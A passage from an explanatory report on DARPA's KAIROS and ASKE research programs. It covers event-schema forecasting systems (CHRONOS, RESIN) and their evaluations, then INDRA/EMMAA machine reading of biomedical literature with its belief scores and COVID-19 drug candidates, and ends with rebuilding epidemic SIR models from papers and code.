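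Participants were much harder to predict than events. In one coup story, CHRONOS filled the role of the thing being planned with "country" instead of a coup. The researchers tried two filters. One dropped participants with low confidence scores, and the other used Wikidata to check that a participant was the right type of thing for the role. The percentages in the table cover only participants that passed at least one filter. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff by looking at how plausibility changed as they moved it. They seem to have used the same judgments for the final results, which would make those results look somewhat better than they should.

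Chang and colleagues argue that LLMs give believable explanations that may not be reliable, but they did not include a baseline in which an LLM read the same articles and predicted what would happen next. An LLM could probably have suggested that someone would review the response to the spill. The experiment shows that schemas can produce sensible predictions, but not how much they add.

### What the explanation guarantees

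An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Research cited in the CHRONOS paper found that an LLM can give a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. Chang and colleagues write that their own system's explanations are "guaranteed" to be faithful.

This claim is partly correct. CHRONOS predicted the lessons because neighboring steps had matches and the step above them had an AND gate. The justification lists those matches, and without any of them the prediction would not have appeared. The analyst can also read the sentence about the contingency plan, see that it contains nothing about lessons, and decide how much to trust the inference.

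But the explanation does not cover how CHRONOS made each match. The sentence about the contingency plan matched a step because a neural network gave the pair a high score, and nobody can read the reason for that score from the network's weights. The same network chose the schema and set the extra weight for telling events. In the two mass-shooting stories, the explanation could have been an accurate list of matches to the wrong schema. Errors in translation or extraction would also carry over into the explanation.

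The gate has no source document either. Chang and colleagues tried extracting schemas from Wikipedia and Wikidata, prompting LLMs for them and writing them by hand, so the rule that spills lead to lessons could have come from an LLM. CHRONOS guarantees an accurate record of the last step of its reasoning, which an LLM's account of itself does not, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right.

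### RESIN and the test of hidden events

Another KAIROS team, led from the University of Illinois, handled matching and prediction differently. *RESIN-11* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for 11 kinds of news event, from disease outbreaks to kidnappings, that takes in speech, images and video as well as text. GPT-3 drafted its schemas, and people then corrected and extended them.

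RESIN-11 matches events to schema steps by looking for the assignment X that maximizes

Σ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ − c × Q(X)

where Xᵢⱼ is 1 if event i matches step j and 0 otherwise, and Aᵢⱼ measures how similar their names are according to WordNet, a dictionary that groups related words. Q(X) counts the pairs of events whose order in the news conflicts with their order in the schema, and c sets the penalty for each conflict. Suppose a spill schema has one inspection before the release and another after it, and the news reports a release followed by an inspection. With a similarity of 1 for every match and c at 0.5, matching the report to the later inspection scores 2. Matching it to the earlier one breaks the order and scores 1.5. A person could redo this calculation by hand, which is not true of CHRONOS's matching scores, though the events and their order still come from neural networks.

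RESIN-11 uses two small neural networks to predict missing steps. One uses what surrounds a candidate step in the schema, and the other uses the paths that connect it to steps that already have matches. The software averages their probabilities, and if the result is above a threshold such as 0.5, it adds the step and then considers the steps next to it. *Schema-Guided Event Graph Completion* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in detail.

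Their test was stricter than a plausibility judgment. They removed 10% of the events from each event graph and checked whether the method put back the right ones. Its F1 scores, with the best competing score in parentheses, were 0.592 (0.522) for car bombings, 0.543 (0.428) for suicide bombings, 0.483 (0.289) for bombings in general and 0.455 (0.412) for pandemics. None of the competitors was an LLM. The pandemic test had only six graphs, and the 4.3-point lead there was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

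Wang and colleagues also tried simply predicting every schema step that had no match, which scored between 0.061 and 0.278. CHRONOS's annotators might have rated the same predictions very highly, because nearly every step in a good pandemic schema is plausible for a pandemic. The hidden-event test has the opposite fault of being too strict, since it counts a predicted event as an error if the event happened but no article mentioned it.

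In another experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly changed links in the car-bombing schema, and the full method still performed reasonably well even with half of the links changed. They present this as resistance to errors in the schema. It also suggests that the method depends less on the schema's structure than an analyst would think from the diagram, and that the links do little to explain its predictions.

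The Illinois team also tested whether the output helps people. *RESIN-EDITOR* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a viewer that shows whether each event came from the documents, the schema or both. Users can click an event to see the supporting passage or a box around the relevant part of an image, and they can correct mistakes. The researchers compared people using the viewer with people who had only the source documents, on three disease outbreaks and a set of bombings in Mogadishu.

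| Task | Documents only (F1) | With the viewer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding events | 72.1 | 80.4 |
| Finding participants | 63.0 | 77.8 |
| Matching events to the schema | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Predicting events | 55.7 | 77.8 |

The gain in prediction is large, and this test comes closer than anything else in these papers to measuring how much schemas help an analyst. But it used only four batches of news, and the main text does not give the number of participants or identify who decided which predictions were right. If the right answers came from the same schemas that the viewer displays, users could have read many of them off the screen.

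### The official evaluations

Each team designed the tests of its own system. DARPA also paid for outside evaluations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote the scoring software, and the Linguistic Data Consortium prepared the news documents and judged the output by hand.

According to Chen and colleagues, the Phase 1 evaluation used 11 incidents. Nine were bombings or bomb plots, such as the 2017 Manchester Arena attack. The other two, mass shootings in El Paso and Orlando, were a surprise test of whether systems could handle a related kind of event. Each incident came with 10 to 15 documents in English and Spanish, some of them irrelevant. The consortium did not annotate or assess the Orlando shooting, so the manual results cover 10 incidents.

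KAIROS tested systems on the incidents under two conditions. In the end-to-end condition, they had to extract events from the documents and use them to fill in a schema. In the oracle condition, they received an event graph made by people and only had to match it to a schema library. If a system did badly with the documents but well with the supplied graph, its extraction software was at fault. If it did badly with both, the schemas or the matching were probably at fault. Software scored the oracle results, and people assessed the end-to-end results.

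According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Assessment Data Included in this Release*, assessors first decided whether the filled-in schema was about the right incident. If it was, they tried to match each of its events to one in a reference version that annotators had made. When an event matched, they compared the participants. When a relevant event had no match, they checked the documents for it, because a system could have correctly found an event that the annotators had left out.

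After the evaluation, the assessors grouped duplicates among the correct extra events. They also judged whether events for which a system had given no source passage, which would include predictions, were relevant to the incident. Relevance, like plausibility, is an easy standard for a prediction to meet.

Assessors were also told to be "lenient but principled" and to give credit where they could. They looked at only the first two filled-in schemas per incident from each combination of systems that NIST had selected. They assessed events in order of the systems' confidence, highest first, and did not get to all of them. They also skipped output too incomplete for a person to understand. A score based on their judgments would therefore reflect a system's better output and probably overstate its overall accuracy.

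Phase 2B was harder. *Spanless Event Annotation for Corpus-Wide Complex Event Understanding* (Bies, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 incidents, three each of spills (including the Mauritius spill), riots, disease outbreaks, terrorist attacks and coups. The documents were in English, Spanish and Russian. The consortium avoided articles that summed up a whole incident, so systems had to piece the story together from partial reports, as an analyst following the news would.

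For each incident, annotators wrote a reference list of the 13 to 28 events and relations that mattered. If hundreds of people fell ill, the list had one illness event that covered them all. Such lists involve much judgment. Lists by different annotators agreed with each other with an F-score of 0.75, so even a person would not have matched the reference perfectly.

Annotators recorded which documents mentioned each event. The most useful result was that the organizers could withhold some documents and check whether systems predicted the events in them. For a 2014 mine spill in the Mexican state of Sonora, the reference list includes the closure of more than 300 wells. If the organizers withheld every article about the wells, a system could earn credit by predicting the closure. A vague prediction about lessons learned would earn nothing unless a withheld document reported it.

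CHRONOS probably faced this test. Chang and colleagues count 40 documents for their three spill stories, while Bies and colleagues count 74 for the same three incidents. Some of the difference may be videos, because CHRONOS works on text, but there were only 14. The organizers probably withheld much of the rest. For these stories, the CHRONOS paper reports only how plausible the predictions were, not how many of the hidden events the system predicted.

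### Where the scores are

No program-wide scores appear to be public. Bies and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that the KAIROS evaluation results were "not yet publicly available". NIST's web page for the *KAIROS Evaluation Software* describes programs that calculate scores and draw charts but gives no results.

The nearest thing to a public record is *KAIROS Phase 1 Evaluation Source Data, Annotation, and Assessment* (Chen, Tracey and colleagues, 2026), a data package that the Linguistic Data Consortium released on June 15, 2026. It contains the assessors' individual judgments and the system output they judged, and outsiders can license it. The documentation gives no totals, but a researcher could use the package to work out how often Phase 1 systems found the right events. The consortium removed the teams' names, so the package doesn't show which team did best. It also covers only Phase 1,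 so it doesn't show how systems did on the hidden documents of Phase 2B.

The Illinois team did publish scores for the parts of RESIN-11, mostly on standard tests. On English text, F1 was 64.1 for finding events and 49.7 for finding their participants. The system found 63.2% of the correct matches between events and schema steps, and F1 for predicting missing events was 45.5. These figures suggest that extraction, which had already limited the learned schemas, was a problem here too, because missed events and participants leave the system less to match and predict from. The scores can't replace the official results, because the team chose the tests and used different ones for different parts.

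### Forecasting without schemas

By the time KAIROS's results began to reach the public, LLMs had become the obvious alternative. An LLM can read the articles and answer a question about the future without a schema library, an event graph or a matching program. It is surprisingly hard to establish whether LLMs answer such questions better than a schema-based system does.

Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a quarter of ForecastQA, a set of questions about news events that other researchers published in 2021. When they simply gave GPT-4 the background and asked for an answer, it was right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing on yes-or-no questions. People scored 74.6%.

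They then had GPT-4 build a graph of which background events caused which others. Four copies of the model, told to focus on time order, shared participants, preconditions and common sense, proposed and discussed causal links, and a fifth copy settled disagreements. GPT-4 then answered yes if it could place the event in question at the end of a causal chain. Accuracy rose to 62.7%, but BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached up to 67.4% after training on the task.

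The method helped more on a second test, where the task was to pick the next event from a list. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 13% to 55% when it was given only the other events, and from 38% to 61% when it was also given the text around them.

This supports part of the idea behind KAIROS, since making the structure explicit improved a neural network's predictions. It offers less support for schemas themselves, because the LLM builds a new graph for each incident, so nobody has to maintain a library of templates or pick the right one. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the 51.3% result is a poor guide to how well current LLMs can forecast.

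A fair comparison on the KAIROS incidents would also be difficult. They took place between 2010 and 2022, and a current LLM's training data almost certainly covers how the Mauritius spill turned out, so the LLM could recall the hidden events instead of predicting them. A fair test would need incidents that began after the LLM's training data ended, the same documents for both systems, and a check of the predictions against what happened later. Neither the CHRONOS paper nor the RESIN papers include such a comparison.

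### What became of the tools

KAIROS has ended, and most of its public output is data and research software. Besides the Phase 1 package, the Linguistic Data Consortium has released *KAIROS Phase 2 Quizlet* (Chen et al., 2025), a smaller set of documents and annotations that teams used to prepare for the second phase. Anyone can install RESIN-11 or download the code for RESIN-EDITOR. Freedman and colleagues report that the University of Southern California team also built a repository of schemas, each with a plain-language description of its steps and links to Wikidata.

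None of the papers on CHRONOS or RESIN describes analysts using the systems in their jobs. Chang and colleagues list several obstacles to deployment. KAIROS evaluators had asked for clearer and more concise output, but an event graph with hundreds of items is hard to summarize, and a diagram that shows time order, participants and sub-steps together is hard to read. The team settled on a text outline alongside a diagram. They also wanted to let users edit a schema and immediately see how the predictions changed, which the system could not yet do.

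Chang and colleagues expected LLMs to play a more direct part in future versions, perhaps by generating the predictions. That would remove the rule that currently connects each prediction to its evidence, and they left open whether they could then guarantee anything about the explanations.

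## ASKE in biology: models that update themselves from new papers

Software that reads scientific papers can pool evidence from thousands of them for a single claim, because a biological mechanism should appear in every laboratory that looks for it. KAIROS systems could rarely do this with a dozen news articles about an event that happened once, such as an oil spill. One ASKE team built such paper-reading software for cancer research and later applied it to COVID-19.

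### What DARPA asked for

DARPA described the problem in its 2018 solicitation, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)*. Computational models can predict how a complex system will behave and explain why, but experts build them slowly and by hand. The models often reflect their builders' biases and gaps in knowledge. Few scientists are expert programmers, so the code tends to contain errors and is hard to check or update.

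DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first, machine-assisted curation, would extract causal relations from papers, documentation and model code, add them to existing models, and generate executable code. Teams in the second, machine-assisted inference, would turn an expert's question into model runs. The question could involve a forecast or a counterfactual, such as what would have happened if a government had acted earlier. In both areas DARPA wanted explanations that people could read. One intended use was to verify published scientific results automatically.

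An ASKE team could receive up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and, if DARPA chose to continue, up to $700,000 for a 12-month proof of concept. DARPA planned for work to start on November 1, 2018, about six weeks after the deadline for proposals. Teams had to measure accuracy and robustness, compare their methods with the best alternatives, give a live demonstration in month 15 and normally release their code as open source. A team at Harvard Medical School had already written much of the software it needed.

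### From sentences to statements

The Harvard project was the Ecosystem of Machine-Maintained Models with Automated Analysis (EMMAA). *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction*, a project summary by Bachman and Gyori, puts the number of new biomedical articles at 3,000 a day, far more than anyone can follow. EMMAA collects new articles daily, adds relevant findings to a set of models and retests each model that changes. The team called its goal "push science" in EMMAA's *ASKE Month 7 Milestone Report*. A scientist would register a question, such as how a drug affects a protein, and get an email when a new paper changed the model's answer.

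An older program, the Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler (INDRA), turns the text into data. Its basic unit is the Statement, which *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly* describes. Suppose a paper reports that the protein MAP2K1 phosphorylates the protein MAPK1 at site T185, meaning that it attaches a phosphate group there. Phosphorylation often switches a protein on or off. The Statement records the type of mechanism, the two proteins with their database identifiers, the site, and the evidence. It can also record conditions, such as a mutation that a protein must have.

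Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) ran the largest published test of this process, described in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining*. They collected 567,507 articles about human genes, but had only the abstract for 68% of them. Six reading programs, or readers, processed all or part of the collection. A typical reader parses the grammar of a sentence, finds the names of proteins and chemicals, matches each name to a database entry, and identifies how the proteins and chemicals are related. The readers produced about 5.9 million raw Statements, and manually compiled databases added about 730,000.

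INDRA then cleans up the raw Statements. It discards sentences that only pose a hypothesis, such as "we tested whether" one protein activates another. "ER" can mean estrogen receptor, endoplasmic reticulum or emergency room, and some readers always assign it the same meaning, so INDRA tries to correct such names with trained models that use the surrounding text. INDRA then dropped the 38% of Statements that still contained a name matching no database entry, often a vague word like "signaling". After further filters, such as one that kept only human genes, about 2.9 million Statements remained.

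### Duplicates and contradictions

INDRA merges Statements that describe the same mechanism and keeps every supporting sentence or database entry as a mention. Merging reduced the 2.9 million Statements to about 900,000. The Statement that the proteins TP53 and MDM2 bind to each other had 2,494 mentions, but 63% of Statements had only one.

Some Statements are more general versions of others. "MEK phosphorylates ERK" is a general version of the MAP2K1 example, since MAP2K1 belongs to the MEK family and MAPK1 to the ERK family. INDRA links the two and counts evidence for the specific Statement toward the general one, but not the reverse, because a paper about the MEK family may not concern MAP2K1.

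Contradictions are harder to handle. If some papers report that A activates B and others that A inhibits B, INDRA keeps both Statements and scores them separately. Bachman and colleagues write that many such conflicts reflect real disagreement in the literature and that the field still has no systematic way to handle them. Context explains some of the conflicts. For example, the mutated, cancer-causing form of the protein BRAF raises production of another protein, MITF, while normal BRAF in pigment cells lowers it. Because a Statement can record the mutation, INDRA can represent both findings without a conflict if the reading software detected the mutation.

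Explicit denials do lower a Statement's score. In a later version of INDRA's code, the combined score is p × (1 − q), where p is the score from supporting evidence and q is the score from evidence that the mechanism does not occur. With the default error rates, one denial would cut a score of 0.92 to about 0.3.

### The belief score

INDRA gives every Statement a belief score, which estimates the probability that at least one reader extracted it correctly. The formula assumes that each reader makes two kinds of error. A random error affects one sentence, for example when awkward grammar confuses the program. A systematic error affects every sentence of a certain kind, for example when the program always takes an abbreviation to mean the wrong protein. If r is a reader's random error rate, s its systematic error rate and n the number of mentions it found, then

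belief = 1 − [s + (1 − s) × rⁿ]

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks toward zero but s stays the same, so repeated reports from one reader can never raise the belief above 1 − s. When several readers support a Statement, INDRA multiplies the terms in square brackets, one per reader, and subtracts the product from 1.

An early version of INDRA's code sets r at 0.3 and s at 0.05 for three of the readers, called Reach, Sparser and TRIPS. One mention from Reach gives an error probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.335, so the belief is 0.665. Two mentions raise it to 0.86, three to 0.92 and ten to almost exactly 0.95, which is the ceiling. One mention each from Reach and Sparser gives 1 − 0.335 × 0.335, or 0.89, slightly better than two from Reach alone. Ten from each would give 0.9975, because the formula treats it as unlikely that both readers have the same systematic fault. (The code omits the factor 1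 − s, which lowers a single reader's score by at most 0.015.)

For example, Sparser found ten mentions, in ten publications, of the proteins MAOA and MAOB binding to each other. All ten readings were wrong, because the papers reported a statistical association and Sparser took "association" to mean physical contact. A formula that allowed only for random error would have given this Statement a belief of more than 0.9999. INDRA's formula also allows for a reader making the same mistake every time, so it caps the belief at 0.95, which is still far too high for a false claim.

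The assumption that different readers make independent mistakes is also only approximately true. One paper reported finding no direct phosphorylation of the protein PPARγ by MST2, and three readers extracted the opposite. If all three had the default error rates, the formula would give the false Statement a belief of 0.96.

### How accurate the reading was

Bachman and Gyori measured real error rates by checking about 1,800 Statements by hand against the source sentences and, where necessary, the rest of the paper. They counted a Statement as correct if at least one mention supported it. The table shows the share of correct Statements by reader, with the number checked in parentheses. The last row shows the belief formula's predictions with the default error rates for Reach, Sparser and TRIPS.

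| Reader | One mention | Two mentions | Ten mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 48% (119) | 63% (41) | 83% (24) |
| Sparser | 36% (25) | 52% (25) | 92% (12) |
| MedScan | 66% (96) | 71% (31) | 68% (19) |
| TRIPS | 79% (199) | 90% (51) | 100% (9) |
| RLIMS-P | 80% (109) | 92% (26) | 100% (25) |
| Belief formula, default rates | 67% | 86% | 95% |

The defaults greatly overestimated the reliability of Reach and Sparser and somewhat underestimated that of TRIPS. This matters because Reach and Sparser, along with MedScan, supplied most of the Statements, and most Statements have a single mention. RLIMS-P did well partly because it extracts only phosphorylation. MedScan's accuracy hardly improved with more mentions, which suggests that its errors were mostly systematic.

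About 73% of the Statements checked were correct, but the researchers deliberately included many with a lot of mentions, so the figure for all 900,000 is probably lower. For Statements that only Reach had found, accuracy rose from one mention to two and then stayed roughly level. After two mentions, only agreement with other reading systems was good evidence that Reach was right.

An earlier paper that Bachman and Gyori also co-wrote, *Re-curation and rational enrichment of knowledge graphs in Biological Expression Language*, gave a lower figure. On average across the genes examined, 35.75% of INDRA's Statements were correct before people edited them, and 74.63% were usable afterward. The rest could not be expressed in the chosen format or contained nothing relevant to the gene. Some of the errors came from converting INDRA's output into another format rather than from the reading systems.

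Fitting the error rates to the hand-checked data gave better results than the defaults, and a random forest did better still. It combines the votes of 2,000 decision trees trained on the checked Statements, and it uses extra clues such as the length of the sentence and whether the word "promoter" appears. Promoters are stretches of DNA, and the machine readers often mistook a protein binding to one for a protein binding to another protein. The random forest is less transparent than the belief formula, which anyone can work out on paper.

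To see whether the random forest's scores worked as probabilities, Bachman and colleagues compared them with BioGRID, an expert-compiled database of protein interactions. About 26,000 of INDRA's interactions were in BioGRID and 101,000 were not. Statements with higher scores were much more likely to be in the database, which is good evidence that the scores rank Statements sensibly.

It is less certain that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct. In every range of scores, the share of Statements found in BioGRID was below the average score. The researchers attribute the gap to at least 28,600 correct interactions that BioGRID's experts had not yet added. But scores that were too high would produce the same gap. The random forest learned from Statements chosen to have many mentions, so its scores may well be somewhat too high. The researchers confirmed one missing interaction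 by hand, between the proteins KIF1C and RAB6A, which had a score of 0.82 and 40 mentions. Checking a few hundred others by hand would have been a more direct test.

### Testing a model against experiments

EMMAA selects the Statements relevant to a disease or pathway and joins them into a network. EMMAA's *ASKE Month 13 Milestone Report* listed 11 models. Software maintained eight without help, seven on diseases and one on a pathway. Two others started from sentences written by experts, and the last was about food insecurity. A biology model typically gained 0 to 15 Statements a day.

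The tests come from experiments that people had recorded in a structured form. EMMAA's *Model Testing and Analysis* gives the example that treatment with vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, reduces the phosphorylation of MAPK1. The software first checks that the model contains both the drug and the protein, then looks for a chain of mechanisms connecting them with the right overall direction. Vemurafenib inhibits BRAF (−1), BRAF activates MEK (+1), and MEK phosphorylates MAPK1 (+1). The product of the signs is −1, a reduction, so the model passes. The test report shows the chain in plain English, and the user can trace each link to its sources.

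EMMAA's *ASKE Month 15 Milestone Report* gives results from three sets of tests on a manually written model of the Ras pathway, a signaling route that is often faulty in cancer. The model passed 100 of 182 tests (55%) that experts had extracted from the literature, 120 of 730 (16%) drawn from the Statements in a machine-read model of the same pathway, and 6 of 86 (7%) from a machine-read model of melanoma.

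These low scores are hard to interpret because a test can fail when the model is right. The team looked at a handful of failures and found that some had minor technical causes. Others, such as the test that the protein RPS6KA1 activates RPTOR, showed gaps in the model. At least one test, "PTEN ubiquitinates PTEN", was wrong because the software had misread the three sentences it came from. The team concluded that a good model could help identify suspicious extractions, and expected more of the failures to point to bad tests as the model improved. That seems right, but a surprising discovery would fail in the same way as a misread sentence, so a person still has to check the failures.

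A pass is also weak evidence, because adding a false link to a network can create a new path but cannot remove an old one. A large, careless model will therefore tend to pass more tests than a small, careful one. Long chains can also mislead, since A may activate B in liver cells and B may activate C in nerve cells without A ever affecting C. For this reason, Bachman and colleagues did not count chains of several steps when they used INDRA to explain why certain genes affect cancer cells in similar ways. EMMAA's tests do count them, though the team was aware of the problem. EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 9 Milestone Report* describes collecting 782 passages in which a single paper appears to report two connected steps, as training data for reading software that could recognize real chains.

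EMMAA can also check how a model behaves over time. A user might ask whether phosphorylated ERK rises only briefly. The software translates this question into a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. The formula requires the level to start low, become high at some later point, and eventually stay low. The software then simulates the model and checks the result against the formula. The outcome depends on reaction rates and starting amounts that papers often omit, so a pass applies only to the values used in the simulation.

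### COVID-19 and the drug candidates

When the pandemic began, the team built a COVID-19 model under an extension of the program called ASKE-E. By the time of EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 6 Milestone Report*, the model drew on a literature of about 100,000 papers. Proteins in different viruses often share names, so the team modified the software to account for which virus a paper was about. Volunteers and team members could mark extractions as wrong, and EMMAA then dropped any Statement with no correct evidence left.

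The tests were claims about drugs from a portal run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. According to EMMAA's *ASKE-E Month 1 Milestone Report*, an update raised the number of tests that applied to the COVID-19 model from 1,839 to 2,641, and the number it could explain from 1,643 to 2,398. Its pass rate after the update was 91%, compared with at most 55% for the handmade Ras model. The COVID-19 model was much bigger and had far more possible paths, so its higher pass rate does not mean it was more accurate.

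The team also searched the network for drugs that might work against COVID-19. A query for things that inhibit the disease linked it to the diabetes drug pioglitazone and the blood pressure drug losartan through ACE2, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells. But the team ran this search on a version of the network that does not record whether one thing increases or decreases another, so the results could not show whether either drug would help or harm.

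As a comparison, the team loaded the COVID-19 Disease Map, a model built by a consortium of experts, into EMMAA. After adding drugs and their targets, they could explain ten results from laboratory drug screens and 463 of the broader claims about drugs. For nafamostat, the explanation was that the drug stops the protein TMPRSS2 from activating ACE2, which the virus needs to multiply. Even if such an explanation turns out to be wrong, a biologist can examine each step and design an experiment to test it, which is an advantage over a bare list of drugs.

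In December 2021 DARPA announced that the Harvard researchers had used ASKE tools to produce lists of candidate drugs for laboratory experiments, with "positive early results" for vitamin D and the compound MDL-28170. The announcement included no data or count of failed candidates. Without that count, readers cannot tell whether the lists were better than a virologist's guesses.

Vitamin D has done poorly in COVID-19 trials. A Brazilian trial with 240 hospitalized patients, published in *JAMA* in February 2021, found that a single large dose did not shorten their hospital stay. A British trial with about 6,200 adults, published in the *BMJ* in 2022, found that testing people and offering supplements to those with low levels did not reduce COVID-19 infections. A compound can work in cells and fail in patients, so these trials don't show that the laboratory result was wrong.

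MDL-28170 blocks some of the enzymes that cut up proteins, including ones that can help the virus enter cells. The laboratory evidence for it is stronger, and some of it came first. In a screen of about 12,000 compounds, published in *Nature* in 2020, MDL-28170 stopped the virus from multiplying in cell cultures. That supports the choice of compound but makes it harder to credit ASKE's tools with a discovery, since they were built to find published results. The compound has not become an approved treatment for COVID-19.

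### A correct reading of a wrong paper

The Harvard system's strongest feature is that its claims are traceable. EMMAA's *ASKE Month 6 Milestone Report* describes links from each mechanism in a model, and from each test result, back to the database or paper it came from. A skeptic can find the sentence behind a claim and, if the software misread it, have the Statement removed. A computer can also rerun thousands of tests overnight after every change to a model, which no group of biologists would do by hand.

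The belief score, however, estimates only whether the software read the papers correctly. A Statement can score 0.99 because many papers clearly report a result that later proves false. Ten mentions may also come from a single experiment and nine later papers that cite it. Bachman and colleagues acknowledge that many published studies are unreliable, but argue that software has to read papers accurately before anyone can use it to study which findings hold up. This order was reasonable, since they found that misreading caused the overwhelming majority of incorrect claims in practice. But it meant that EMMAA never delivered the automatic verification of published results that DARPA had listed among the uses of ASKE. A model built from the literature can show that a new finding disagrees with older ones, but deciding which is right takes an experiment.

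### Replacing the readers with LLMs

None of the six readers in the 2023 test was an LLM. By 2025 and 2026, anyone could give an LLM a whole paper and ask for its causal claims in a fixed format. This would replace the first step of INDRA's pipeline without changing the rest. Many of the errors Bachman and Gyori found are ones current LLMs should rarely make, such as missing a "not", confusing a statistical association with physical binding, or picking the wrong meaning of "ER" in a paper about breast cancer. LLMs should also be better at noting the cell type or mutation that explains an apparent contradiction.

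INDRA's distinction between random and systematic error applies to LLMs as well. If an LLM had a random error rate of 0.05 and a systematic rate of 0.02, one mention would give a belief of 0.93, higher than three mentions from Reach would give at the default rates, but further mentions could not raise it above 0.98. Asking the same LLM again would not correct a systematic error either. Adding a second LLM would help less than the formula implies if both had learned the same misconception from similar training text.

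Because an LLM has already learned a great deal of biology, it may also report a familiar mechanism that the paper does not mention, which the older readers mostly did not do. This is an error even when the mechanism is real, because the claim would be attributed to a paper that does not support it, and INDRA would count it as new evidence. Requiring the LLM to quote the supporting sentence partly solves the problem. Ordinary software can confirm that the sentence is in the paper, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim.

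The hand-checked Statements are public, so researchers can measure an LLM's error rates on the same sentences that Reach and Sparser misread. Even with better readers, access to papers would remain a problem. Copyright and publishers' terms limited the Harvard team to abstracts for two-thirds of its collection. When the team searched for the gene BRAF in every abstract and article it could legally process, the number of distinct Statements rose from about 1,500 to 3,300 without any improvement in the readers.

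## From ASKE to ASKEM: rebuilding epidemic models from papers and code

Harvard's EMMAA assembled its models from thousands of separate sentences. Epidemiologists usually write a complete model, as a few equations in a paper and a program that solves them. Other ASKE teams tried to recover such models from papers and programs, so that people who had not written the models could check and change them.

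COVID-19 showed how slow it is to rebuild epidemic models by hand. Galois' *Creating Open and Accessible COVID-19 Data Models* reports that researchers often published a model only as raw mathematics, without the data or the code, so a governor's staff could not easily adapt it. Models with code were hard to adapt too. DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021), the solicitation for ASKE's successor, describes dozens of early pandemic simulators whose assumptions nobody could trace. Even in the best cases, modelers could need weeks to change the code, debug it and validate the result.

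### The SIR model and its hidden assumptions

Many epidemic models build on the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into three compartments: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Three equations give the rate at which each number changes:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, so an infection lasts five days on average. In a town of 1,000 with 10 people infected and 990 susceptible, there are about 5 new infections a day (0.5 × 10 × 990 / 1,000) and 2 recoveries, so the outbreak grows. The ratio β/γ, 2.5 in this example, is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is how many people one infected person infects when nobody is immune.

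The equations assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that recovery brings permanent immunity and that nobody dies. In a program, the second equation might be written as "dI = b\*S\*I/N - g\*I", with b set to 0.5 elsewhere in the file. Someone reading that line can't tell whether the 0.5 came from a published study, a fit to data or a guess, or whether g covers only recoveries or also deaths.

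### From text and code to a typed graph

Software can recover some of this information from the paper. *Variable Extraction for Model Recovery in Scientific Literature* (Liu, Noriega and colleagues, 2024) describes handwritten rules that match a sentence's grammar. One rule looks for the verb "interpret". In "Beta can be interpreted as the effective contact rate", it takes the subject, beta, to be the variable and the phrase after "as" to be its description.

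The code needs a different method. *A Compositional Framework for Scientific Model Augmentation* (Halter, Herlihy and Fairbanks, 2019) presents SemanticModels.jl, an ASKE tool that inserts statements into a scientist's program to record what happens as it runs. From this record it builds a graph whose nodes are types of data and whose links are the functions that turn one type into another. In the team's SIR example, the program stored the parameters (β and γ) and the starting numbers (S, I and R) as the same type, a list of decimals, so the graph did not distinguish them. The team then gave each its own type, which lets software reject a program that confuses them.

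Researchers can also draw the disease itself as a typed graph, with one type of node for compartments and another for processes. Infection takes one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. Recovery takes an infected person and returns a recovered one. *Compositional Scientific Computing with Catlab and SemanticModels* (2020) treats SIR as an infection part joined to a recovery part. To model a fatal disease, a researcher keeps the infection part and replaces the other with one that contains both recovery and death. With D for the dead and μ for the death rate, the new equations are:

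dI/dt = βSI/N − γI − μI

dR/dt = γI

dD/dt = μI

Software can write these equations from the graph. Because each process moves people from one compartment to another, the total across all compartments stays constant. A person editing the code by hand might add the line for D and forget to subtract μI from the line for I. With 100 people infected and μ at 0.01, the program would then count one person a day as both dead and still infectious.

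The graph does not prevent every change of meaning. Suppose the original γ of 0.2 came from a study of how long people stay infectious before they either recover or die. Adding a separate death rate of 0.01 then counts deaths twice. People leave the infected compartment at a rate of 0.21, and R₀ falls from 2.5 to about 2.4 although the disease is the same. The correct change also lowers γ to 0.19, but only someone who knows what γ meant in the paper would make it.

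A mistake of this sort can easily go unnoticed, as in one of the team's own examples, which simulates 20 people moving at random between the three compartments. Both the caption and a comment in the code give ρ as the chance of recovery, but the code keeps an infected person infected with probability ρ, so the chance of recovery is 1 − ρ. If ρ were 0.9, a reader would expect about 90% of infected people to recover at each step, but only about 10% would. Type checking would not catch this, because ρ and 1 − ρ are both numbers between 0 and 1. Comparing the code with its description might, and DARPA later asked ASKEM teams for automated checks of that kind.

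The graph approach helps more as models grow. Splitting SIR into young and old people gives six compartments, two recovery processes and four infection processes, because each group can infect itself and the other. DARPA's example of a very complicated model adds an "exposed" compartment to SIR and divides the population into eight demographic groups in 50 states, which makes 4 × 8 × 50 = 1,600 variables. Few people could write that many equations by hand without a mistake. *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (2022) describes how to build large models from independent smaller ones, so that a researcher can revise one part without rewriting the rest.

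### Fitting national models to one city

Galois, the software company that Launchbury founded, applied its ASKE work to the pandemic. It offered to fit a national model's parameters to a city's data so that officials could estimate when infections would peak, when hospitals would run out of resources, and whether nearby cities would peak at a different time and could share equipment.

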